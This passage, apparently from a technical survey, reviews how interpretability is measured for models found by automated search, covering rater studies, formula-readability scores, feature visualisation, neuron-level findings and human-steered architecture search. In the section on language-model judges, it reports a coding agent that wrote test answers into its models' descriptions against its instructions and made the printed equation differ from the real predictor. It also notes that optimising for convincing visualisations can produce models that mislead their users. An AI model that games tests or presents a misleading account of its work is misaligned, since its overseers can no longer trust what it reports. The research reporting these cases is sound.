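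In the published NIPS (2018) reviews of the paper, one reviewer pointed out that no tree found with human feedback beat the trees found with a proxy, and wondered what the people had contributed. Their feedback may have shown which proxy to use, which the designers couldn't have known in advance. But the reviewer also suggested a more direct way to find that out: give people models that vary on each proxy and see which ones they can use.

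The same reviewer asked whether the score takes correctness into account. It doesn't, so a tree that people misread quickly would score better than one they read correctly but slowly. Accuracy was above 85% in these quizzes, so this probably had little effect, but a larger search might find trees that people misread quickly. The reviewer was also unconvinced by the local trees, because a network can be simple around each input and still be opaque as a whole. In the study, people tested only the ordinary decision trees, not the neural networks.

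Another reviewer questioned the Gaussian process's measure of similarity between models, which compares how much they rely on each feature. Adding dozens of tiny coefficients to a short equation would barely change this measure but make the equation much harder to read.

### Learning which formulas people can read

Genetic programming, which evolves programs or formulas, has a similar problem. Researchers often try to keep formulas readable by minimising the number of parts, but most people would find $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ easier to read than $\sin(\ln x_1)$, even though it has more parts.

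Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, based a better proxy on how well people work with formulas. They gave 334 people multiple-choice questions about what a formula outputs and how it behaves as a variable changes. They multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence and fitted

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{na} - 4.5\,n_c.$$

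Here $\ell$ is the number of parts, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_{na}$ the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, and $n_c$ a measure of how deeply those non-arithmetic operations are nested inside each other. Adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while taking the sine of a term lowers it by at least 4.1. The fit accounts for about half of the variation in the answers.

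This score includes correctness, unlike response time. When the search used it instead of size, the most accurate formulas on the Pareto front had lower errors on most of the 13 datasets. The researchers themselves judged the formulas to be at least as readable. However, the score is less reliable for the much larger formulas the search could build, because the survey used small random ones.

A later system avoids this problem by asking about formulas that the search is currently producing. It is the subject of Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*. It also gives up the quiz and returns to pairwise comparison. While the evolution runs, the user sees two formulas and clicks on the more interpretable one. A small neural network takes six counts for each formula, such as its size and number of constants, and outputs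 a score $\psi$. After each click, the program adjusts the network to reduce

$$l\,(\psi_1 - \psi_2),$$

where $l$ is −1 if the user chose the first formula and 1 if they chose the second. This raises the chosen formula's score relative to the other's. The evolution uses the updated scores immediately, alongside accuracy.

To choose the next question, the program scores each formula ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and shows the user the formulas whose scores vary most. Before the first click, it trains the network briefly on the survey-based score so the search doesn't start with random preferences.

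Sixty-one engineering students used the system on Boston house prices, German credit decisions, or both, for about ten minutes each. They then compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that used size or the survey score, without knowing which was which. For the more complex formulas, the personalised search had a preference gain over the survey score of about 15% on the Boston data and 10% on the German data. Against size, it gained 20% on the Boston data but lost about 7% on the German data, where simple sums already worked well. For simpler formulas, the method made little difference. The personalised search was slightly less accurate.

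The students' tastes were also fairly similar. Virgolin and colleagues compared the rankings from the students' networks, using a measure that is 0 for identical rankings and averages 1 for unrelated ones. Two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, while a student's ranking differed from the survey score's by about 0.20 and from a ranking by size by 0.25. Some pairs of students disagreed much more, but a team with little time could probably pool answers from several people and lose little.

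In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024) tried to extend the method to other kinds of model. They replaced the six counts with a more general description of how often each operation and variable appears, which takes 24 numbers for the Boston data. Forty-two students took part, and on average they preferred the formulas from the searches that had not involved them.

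The students gave only about 50 answers per run, compared with about 100 in the earlier study, and the network often failed to predict their next answer. Nadizar and colleagues blame the combination of few answers and a longer description. Their simulations support this, since the network usually ranked formulas poorly with fewer than 50 answers. Asking about the most uncertain formulas became better than asking at random only after 200 to 400 answers. Students who answered more questions tended to prefer the personalised formulas, though they may have been more interested in the system to begin with.

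### Letting a language model take the test

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the people in simulation tests with a language model, which can answer far more questions than a student will. A coding agent writes a program for a new kind of predictive model for tables of data, and the program fits the model and prints a text description of it. GPT-4o reads only the description and answers questions such as what the model predicts for a given input. The interpretability score is the share of tests GPT-4o passes, and the agent tries to improve both this score and the model's accuracy.

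The agent worked with 43 tests, and the researchers kept another 157 hidden. One of the agent's models, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the hidden tests. TabPFN, the most accurate existing method in the comparison, passed 17% and predicted only slightly better than HingeEBM. Giving a set of the new models to other AI agents also improved their data analyses by 8% to 73%, as judged by GPT-4o, which compared them with analyses by human experts.

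Some of the agent's models scored well on the 43 tests and much worse on the hidden ones. Singh, Tan and colleagues read these models and found that many had the test answers written into their descriptions, although the prompt forbade this. Hidden tests are a good way to catch this kind of reward hacking.

The tests are less good at showing whether a description is complete. HingeEBM prints a simple equation with one slope per feature but makes its predictions with a more complicated function. A reader can pass many tests using the equation and still not know where it differs from that function. In eight of the ten models that the researchers examined closely, the agent had optimised the display separately from the predictor. The researchers also say it is unclear how well the score reflects what people can understand.

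### Easy to predict but unsafe to rely on

All these methods assume that people can use a model well if they can easily simulate or read it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

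As expected, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights predicted its output best. But they were no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, where following it more closely would have improved their estimates. People who saw all eight weights predicted the model's output worst, so showing more of a model can make it harder to use.

The most worrying result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced the apartment far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed its cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Being able to predict the model's high price may also have fixed that price in their minds.

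Two later experiments support this explanation. When people estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes as well as those who didn't. A warning about the unusual layout also removed the difference. A team might therefore gain more from changing how it presents a model than from searching for another one. The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and engineers debugging a neural network may behave differently. Still, a search that rewards models that people can easily simulate would favour the two-feature model with visible weights, even though that version made people worse at catching this error.

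*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem with what people say they prefer. Participants looked at photographs of meals and an AI's judgment of whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. To explain its judgment, it showed either similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People who predicted the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar meals. People who judged the fat content themselves preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals.

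Buçinca and colleagues argue that a simulation task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a real decision can skim or ignore it. If so, a team should test candidates on the engineers' actual work, such as finding out why a network misclassified a photograph. Lage and colleagues' method allows this because it can use any measure of performance in place of response time.

Errors are rare in a good model, which makes it hard to measure how well people catch them. If nine people each answer eight questions and the model is wrong on a quarter of them, there are only 18 chances to catch an error. If people catch about half, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 17 percentage points, even if every answer is independent. Adding more errors to the quiz would give more data, but people trust a model less once they have seen it fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh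 and colleagues put their unusual apartments at the end for this reason.

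## Reviewing feature visualisations of candidate networks

Timed tests suit models that a person can read from start to finish, such as small decision trees and short formulas. An image classifier has thousands of internal units, too many for anyone to follow all its arithmetic by hand. Engineers can instead look at feature visualisations, which are images that a program makes to activate a chosen part of the network strongly. These images give some idea of what that part responds to.

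### Making the image

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes the standard method. The first step is to choose a unit, which in a convolutional network is usually a channel, the output of one filter across the whole image. The method also works for a neuron at a single position, a whole layer, or a class that the network predicts.

The program starts with an image $x$ of random noise. It calculates how the unit's activation $a(x)$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

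$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x a(x)$ lists the effect of each pixel, and $\eta$ is the step size. The program repeats this step many times, a process called gradient ascent. It changes only the image, not the network's weights.

Suppose a unit detects an edge between two pixels. Their brightnesses $p_1$ and $p_2$ range from 0 to 1, and the unit's activation is $p_1 - p_2$. Both pixels start at 0.5, so the activation is 0. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, so a step of 0.1 changes the brightnesses to 0.6 and 0.4 and raises the activation to 0.2. After five steps, the first pixel is white, the second is black, and the activation is at its maximum of 1.

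In a real network, this simple method mostly produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why. They trace part of the problem to pooling and strided convolutions, operations that shrink the image on its way through the network and leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The usual remedy is regularisation, which means maximising

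$$a(x) - \lambda\,\rho(x),$$

where $\rho$ is a penalty for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its strength. One common penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example, a penalty of $(p_1 - p_2)^2$ with $\lambda = 1$ makes 0.5 the best difference, so the image shows a faint grey edge instead of a black and white one. The penalty suppresses noise, but it also weakens the edge that the unit really detects.

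Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, which disrupts very fine patterns. The program can also search only among images generated by a model trained on real photographs. This gives the most realistic results, but a reviewer may not know which details come from the network and which from the image model.

These details could make comparisons between candidate designs unfair. Candidates in a search often differ in their pooling and strides, so two might detect the same things and still produce visualisations of different quality. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that researchers had tuned the method mainly on GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1). To compare several networks, Zimmermann and colleagues had to set the number of steps and the strength of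 one regulariser separately for each. They made no visualisations for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, because no generally accepted method existed.

### What a reviewer sees

A single visualisation of a unit can be misleading even when the method works. The image for one GoogLeNet unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture.

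The same technique revealed a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. However, rewarding differences can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, to images that would otherwise look alike.

Even a varied set of images shows only what activates the unit most. The reviewer doesn't learn what a moderate activation means, which other units tend to be active at the same time, or what later layers do with the unit's output. An engineer could recognise what every unit responds to and still not know why the network mistook a truck for a bus.

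### A protocol for scoring candidates

The following protocol is a construction, to show how a search could use such reviews. Its task comes from experiments by Zimmermann and others.

1. Train the candidate and choose units at random. Draw a layer first and then a unit within it, so that layers with many units don't dominate.
2. For each unit, make nine visualisations and find the nine photographs that activate it most. Show them side by side, next to similar sets for weak activation.
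3. Show the rater two new photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly, and ask which is which.
4. Average the share of correct answers over raters and then over units. Guessing gives 50%.

Units should be chosen at random because almost any network has a few that make attractive pictures. A prediction has a right answer, unlike a rating of how clear the pictures look. Raters shouldn't know which candidate a unit belongs to.

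Suppose a team tests ten units from each of two candidates, with five raters per unit. Raters answer correctly 41 times out of 50 for candidate A and 37 times for candidate B, so the scores are 82% and 74%. To see whether this difference means anything, let $\mu$ be a candidate's average accuracy over all its units and $\tau$ the standard deviation between units. With $m$ units and $k$ independent answers per unit, the standard error of the score is

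$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{k}\right)}.$$

The first term inside the brackets comes from the choice of units, and adding raters can't reduce it. The errors below use invented values of $\mu = 0.80$ and $\tau = 0.12$.

| Units | Raters per unit | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 6.6 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 4.4 points |
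| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.3 points |
| 84 | 30 | 2,520 | 1.5 points |

The 8-point difference between A and B has a standard error of about 9 points, so the team has learned almost nothing about which is better. If the team tested 20 candidates this way, each with a true score of 80%, the winner would score about 92% on average because of the selection effect described earlier.

For a fixed number of answers, testing many units once is better than testing a few units repeatedly, although each extra unit needs its own visualisations. Even then, detecting a true difference of three points (twice its standard error) takes about 1,400 answers per candidate, or four hours of rating at ten seconds each. A search with 1,000 candidates would need about two years of full-time work, so the team could probably review only the finalists this way.

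A random sample can also miss rare units. If 1% of a network's units do something worrying, a sample of ten misses all of them 90% of the time, and a sample of 84 misses them 43% of the time. The average score would barely change even if the sample included one of these units.

### Why look inside at all

Olah gave a more ambitious reason for this kind of review than improving the reward. Evan Hubinger described Olah's views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah added to them in the comments. Olah wrote that most machine learning experiments give the researcher one or two bits of feedback at best, because they show only whether the loss went up or down. Someone who understands the trained network might learn far more from the same experiment.

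Olah's example was InceptionV1, where a cluster of units that detect three-dimensional curvature forms in one place. A designer who wanted the network to detect curvature better could try adding units there. Olah hoped that researchers would eventually design networks deliberately in this way, and would then better understand how the networks fail.

Olah acknowledged that this was still far off. While the team thought about where a few extra units might help, other researchers added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Olah called architecture search a formidable competitor. Olah's best example of success was a study of checkerboard patterns in generated images, which led researchers to replace the kind of layer that caused them. The study was more useful for making models do what their designers intended than for improving benchmark results.

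Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, objected that understanding a particular trained network is different from understanding why an architecture works well. An engineer might identify every unit in a network and still not know whether a wider layer would help. Olah agreed that the two differ but expected the first to lead to the second, partly because leading researchers had said they wanted interpretability to suggest improvements to their models.

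Synthesised images can at least separate models with the same score. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Differences appeared when researchers used the models to synthesise images meant to control neurons' firing and showed the images to monkeys.

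The protocol above loses most of what Olah wanted, because it averages all the reviews. A rater may notice that half the units in one layer detect the same edge, and that would help a designer more than a score of 78%. A team that pays for these reviews should keep the raters' notes as well as their answers.

### What people can predict from the pictures

In one of the best-known experiments with people, Borowski and colleagues (2020, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*) asked participants to predict which of two new photographs would activate a part of GoogLeNet more strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations as a guide, and 92% of the time with photographs that activated the same part. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Photographs were better in most layers, for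 both experts and lay people, and for both hand-picked and randomly chosen visualisations. When participants had only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% with visualisations and 73% with photographs.

This task may favour photographs, because the new images are photographs too. The usual argument for feature visualisations is that they show what causes an activation, whereas photographs also contain things that tend to appear with the cause. If a unit responds to fur, the photographs that activate it most will also contain many eyes and ears.

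In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and other researchers tested whether feature visualisations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They covered part of a photograph with a square, covered a different part in a second copy, and asked people which square changed the unit's activation more. People were right 68% of the time with visualisations, 66% to 67% with alternatives such as photographs, and 60% with no reference images. The visualisations therefore helped, but had no clear advantage over photographs.

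The largest of these experiments, by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023, is the most relevant to architecture search because it compared networks. They chose nine image classifiers that differed in size, architecture, training data and training method, and drew 84 units at random from each. Thirty raters, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged each unit. A rater saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose between two new photographs. Raters had to pass practice questions first, and the researchers mixed in obvious questions to catch inattentive raters. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses.

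With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs appeared slightly worse. Accuracy was lower with feature visualisations for every network that had them, and it tended to fall as the network's performance on ImageNet rose. This went against Olah's expectation that more capable networks would have clearer concepts until they reached roughly human ability.

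A search that used this score would have found little difference between those nine networks, even with thousands of answers per network. But people had designed all nine for accuracy, and a search for interpretability might find designs whose scores differ more. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that designers would have to aim for interpretability explicitly.

Their result also depended on easy questions. The new photographs were the ones in the ImageNet dataset that activated the unit most and least, and people did much worse with photographs that had less extreme activations. A team should therefore include some harder questions, or it may conclude that its engineers understand a unit when they can recognise what activates it only in extreme cases.

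The test also gives high scores to units whose behaviour people can match to examples, even if they cannot say what the units do. Suppose a unit responds to both cats and cars, and its nine reference photographs show five cats and four cars. A rater who sees a new photograph of a car next to one of a lake will choose the car, so this unit can score 100%.

### Scoring units without raters

Because human answers are so expensive, researchers have tried to compute a score for each unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared units' activations with photographs in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts and textures. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if it is active in roughly the area that people outlined for that concept. Once the labels exist, a program can score any network, and Bau and colleagues used the method to study the effects of depth,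 width, dropout and batch normalisation. Their study came close to ranking architectures by interpretability, six years before the large experiment with people.

ResNet did better than GoogLeNet on this count, but the raters in 2023 found ResNet-50 no easier to interpret. The two methods measure different things. A unit can respond to something recognisable that the dataset has no label for, and a network with more units has more chances to match a concept. A search guided by the count would have favoured a design that people found no clearer.

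Zimmermann and colleagues released their raters' responses, including the confidence and response time for each answer, as a dataset for developing better automated scores. They suggested that a model able to predict people's answers could help to optimise networks directly for interpretability. Their own first attempts at a score used simple properties of a unit's activations, including sparsity (how rarely the unit is active). They found no meaningful relationship between sparsity and interpretability, although it seems reasonable that a unit which responds to very few images would be easier to understand.

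Later work automated the two-photograph test by replacing the rater with a model of image similarity, which picks the new photograph that looks more like the references. The model's success on a unit correlates well with human raters' success, and researchers have used it on more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. More accurate vision models tended to have less interpretable units. If the same is true within a search space, a team would have to trade accuracy against interpretability, and the Pareto front would show how much accuracy the team would lose by choosing a more interpretable network.

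### When the picture looks tidy

People may prefer candidates with tidy visualisations even if those candidates perform worse or are no easier to understand. Meta AI (2020) described research on class selectivity, a neuron's preference for one type of image, such as cats. The researchers found that networks could do without much of this selectivity, and that training them to have more of it lowered their accuracy. A neuron that responds only to cats is appealing because anyone can say what it does, so raters may reward such neurons and push the search towards worse networks.

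A visualisation can also look meaningful when it reveals little about the network. Olah and colleagues visualised random combinations of units and found that these often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such findings to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues report that many interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They argue that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives and say how uncertain it is.

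This suggests running the protocol on the same architecture before training, as a control. An untrained unit may happen to respond to bright images, which raters could easily predict. If a hypothetical candidate scored 72% before training and 80% after, learning would account for only eight of the 30 points above chance. Without the control, a search might find architectures full of units that respond to brightness or colour, whose responses are easy to predict but do little to explain how the network recognises a truck.

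Automated scores need similar checks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds shortcuts in the data used to test written explanations of parts of a language model. These shortcuts can inflate the scores, and the paper offers ways to remove them or separate their effect. In a test with photographs, the equivalent check is to have some raters answer without references. In the 2021 experiment, those raters were right 60% of the time, so measuring from 50% would have more than doubled the apparent benefit of the visualisations.

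A more basic problem is that a feature visualisation need not show what the unit does on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 that visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead. If a network is trained for accuracy alone, there may be little reason for the pictures to misrepresent how its units ordinarily behave. A search that rewards good-looking pictures creates a reason, even if nobody intends to deceive. It keeps the designs with the best pictures, whether those come from clear units or from some quirk of the architecture that affects only the visualisation method. Olah and co-authors had warned, in an article that Hubinger quotes, that a model optimised to look right in an interface may end up fooling the people who use it.

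Asking raters to predict activations on real photographs gives some protection against misleading visualisations, which should lead raters to wrong answers. It won't help if raters can answer correctly from the nine reference photographs alone. The team could have some raters use only the visualisations and others only the photographs, and investigate any candidate where the two groups' scores differ by an unusual amount.

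The search might also move the confusing parts of the computation to places where reviewers don't look. In 2022, researchers replaced one operation in a language model and raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, with no loss in performance. They suspected that the change had made some other features harder to see, an effect that a score based on the neurons would have missed.

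### The neuron findings of late 2026

Unit-by-unit review makes sense only if single units are meaningful, and for several years most researchers doubted this. The unit that responds to cats and cars became a standard example of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to break activations down into more understandable features. Using them in an architecture search would mean training one for every candidate and then deciding whether the candidate or the autoencoder caused a bad review.

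Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that this view came from misreading the evidence. Cammarata helped find the early examples at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. A news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), describes the new account of the famous neuron, in which it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata finds that neurons in language models often grow by extending to related things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated concepts.

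The essay's result on InceptionV1 matters most for architecture search. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable, though neurons in the smaller ones represented coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

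If this holds up, architecture can make a very large difference to how understandable a network's units are, so a search over architectures could find more understandable ones. It also fits Olah's hope that looking inside a network would reveal design faults, since Cammarata blames the confusing neurons on architectural problems that made the late layers overflow. Poor visualisation tools had made the problem look worse.

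The result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment, in which newer architectures were no easier to interpret. Differences in measurement may explain some of the gap. Raters in 2023 only had to match a photograph to examples, which is possible even for a neuron that responds to several different things, so the original GoogLeNet could score well. Cammarata asked whether a neuron makes sense, and an expert who has spent months studying a network may see a pattern that a paid rater with ten seconds would miss. A test in which raters explain neurons from both versions, without knowing which is which, would help settle the question.

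Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Other groups have found similar results with different methods.

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.
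- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model could use a description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which is roughly what a feature visualisation does with images.
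- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, it contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Shone and Dunlap also give an example of what a reviewer can miss by looking only at inputs. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The two texts have nothing else in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. A feature visualisation likewise shows what activates a unit but not what the unit contributes, so reviewers of a candidate network should probably see both.

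Tigges and colleagues' results also answer the worry that feature visualisations show only extreme activations. When they removed the weakest 92% of activations in the part of the model they studied, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If image classifiers behave similarly, the strongest activations are the ones reviewers most need to understand. The same researchers found that some neurons really are polysemantic.

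Several researchers quoted in one news report think these results change little. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. A network with clear neurons can still be far too large for anyone to understand. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

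inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on this problem. For 23 language models, the group measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 800 hours to review the neurons that the largest model uses for one token. The group has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

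The findings therefore mean that a random sample of units is more informative, since each unit is more likely to have a function that a person can recognise, but a sample of 84 units is no more complete. Reviewers may learn more by choosing neurons for a purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of language models before and after further training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had introduced. A search could similarly compare a child design with its parent, although their neurons would be harder to match because the search usually trains each design from scratch.

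Cammarata also warns against treating "cleanliness" as a precise score to optimise. The exact percentage depends on how weak an activation the reviewer counts and on what the reviewer treats as one concept. For instance, a neuron that detects related idioms in two languages could count as detecting one concept or two. If reviewers of different candidates decide this differently, their scores aren't comparable.

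### Whether a search has used such reviews

No published architecture search appears to have included people's reviews of feature visualisations in its reward. Carmichael and colleagues' search for introspectable networks used no raters. Another search, for networks that analyse DNA, also had nobody review the candidates, but it rewarded designs whose learned weights resembled what biologists already knew. Rewarding this resemblance moderately made the networks much more interpretable without reducing their accuracy, while rewarding it more heavily made them less accurate.

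Zimmermann and colleagues had people review networks, but not as part of a search, and Cammarata changed an architecture and inspected the results personally. A team that wanted to combine the two approaches could first check whether the candidates in its search space differ enough for raters to notice. It could take 50 trained designs at random and collect 300 answers on each, which is about 42 hours of rating at ten seconds per answer. Each design's score would have a standard error of 2.3 points, so the scores would vary by about that much even if all 50 designs were equally interpretable. If they vary no more than that, the search would mostly select designs that scored well by chance.

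## Steering the search and correcting the reward directly

A reviewer's response time or choice between two networks leaves out most of what they have learned. An engineer who has spent an hour studying a candidate network may know that one kind of layer never helps, or that the reward has no term for memory use. They can use this knowledge to redirect the search or correct the reward, by hand or through a language model.

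### Pruning and redirecting a search

*Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate* (Cashman, Perer and colleagues, 2019) presents REMAP, a visual tool for people who want to direct an architecture search themselves. REMAP trains 100 small random networks, which takes about four hours on a laptop, and plots their accuracy against their size. The user picks a promising network and runs two kinds of experiment on it. An ablation removes one layer and retrains the network to see how much that layer contributed. A variation makes random changes within limits the user sets for each layer, such as allowing the program to adjust a layer but not remove it. REMAP trains each new network in one to three minutes and adds it to the plot.

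To design the tool, Cashman and colleagues interviewed four experienced model builders. All four said that a person would not improve on an automated search if the data were clean and there was enough time and computing power. Three thought that when computing power was limited, a person could help by pointing the search towards more interesting designs.

The same four people later tried REMAP for up to an hour. They first looked for the most accurate classifier for the CIFAR-10 images. They then looked for a classifier for a bird-watching app, one that recognised birds and cats well and had fewer than 100,000 parameters. One participant found a network that recognised birds well, then searched networks with similar predictions for one that also recognised cats well. All four managed to choose a network for each task, but they wanted finer control because the variations produced many networks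 they had no use for. In response, Cashman and colleagues added an editor for building networks by hand. They did not report how accurate the chosen networks were, so the study doesn't show whether steering led to better designs.

The builders' view is reasonable when the reward is right. Overall accuracy is the wrong reward for the bird-watching app, so more computing power might only find a network that is better at frogs and trucks. A person can correct for this by steering the search. They could also rewrite the reward to count only birds and cats, so they wouldn't have to steer the next search too.

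*NAS-Navigator* (Tyagi, Xie and Mueller, 2022) lets people steer a faster kind of search. Like DARTS, this search trains one large network that contains every candidate, so it can test a candidate without training it from scratch. It scores each operation by the accuracy of the candidates that used it. Users see these scores and how many candidates used each operation, and can delete an operation that has done badly many times. They can also select a region on a map of similar designs and confine the search to it.

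Six people used the tool to try to match the accuracy of published methods on two image datasets.

| Who ran the search | Computation (GPU-days) | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (automated) | 1.4 to 2.0 | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Three experts | 0.6 to 0.9 | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Three non-experts | 0.8 to 1.5 | 3.2% | 18.6% |

The experts used about half as much computation as the automated search, but their networks were no more accurate. The experts only had to reach a target range, whereas the automated search ran for 1,000 iterations, so some of the difference may come from stopping early. Four of the six experts had helped to design the tool.

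In a separate session, one expert started from a template based on AlexNet, an older image classifier. The search favoured a 7-by-7 convolution in the third layer, and the expert didn't believe this result. The expert had the search try more networks containing the operation instead of deleting it. Most scored well, and the expert accepted the result. The final network reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for AlexNet. Without a suggestion from the search, the expert then added batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a stable range, and accuracy rose to 76.3%.

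Deleting the operation would have been riskier. In the NAS-Bench-201 space, banning one of the five operations everywhere leaves $4^6 = 4{,}096$ of the 15,625 designs, so the search has only about a quarter as many to consider. But if the best design uses the banned operation, the search can never find it. Another of Tyagi and colleagues' experts warned that, for this reason, a mistaken edit could be a disaster.

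Pruning also leaves the reward unchanged, so if a team bans an operation because it earned undeserved reward, the next search may exploit the same error through a different operation.

### Naming the criterion to improve

A person can also guide a search by naming the criterion they most want to improve. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) call this an improvement request in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*. The person looks at one candidate's measurements and names a criterion, such as speed.

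To learn from this answer, the program needs a model of what the person wants. Ozaki and colleagues mainly use the utility

$$U(f) = \min\left(\frac{f_1}{w_1}, \dots, \frac{f_L}{w_L}\right),$$

where $f_1$ to $f_L$ are the candidate's scores on $L$ criteria and the weights $w$ add up to 1. The criterion with the lowest score relative to its weight determines the utility, so improving any other criterion makes no difference. A request for speed therefore suggests that speed is the one holding the candidate back. The program allows for some error in the answers.

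Suppose a candidate scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for speed, and the person asks for more speed. If the answer is reliable, $0.3/w_{\text{speed}}$ is less than $0.6/w_{\text{accuracy}}$, so the weight on speed is above 1/3. The search then finds a candidate that scores 0.5 on both, and the person asks for more accuracy, so the weight on speed must be below 1/2. Together, the two requests imply that the person wants an accuracy score between one and two times the speed score.

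The program chooses which candidate to ask about by estimating how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights. In simulations with one comparison and one request per step, it estimated the weights of ten criteria fairly accurately after a few tens of steps. On two test functions, requests alone and comparisons alone both worked better than searching for the whole Pareto front, and using both together worked better still on one of the functions. Another test tuned an image classifier with ten criteria, one for each class of CIFAR-10, so a user with the bird-watching app in mind could answer "cats".

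Ozaki and colleagues simulated all of their users and gave most of them exactly the kind of utility that the program assumed. A real engineer might ask for more speed because they know an easy way to get it, even if accuracy matters more to them. The program would then give speed too much weight.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

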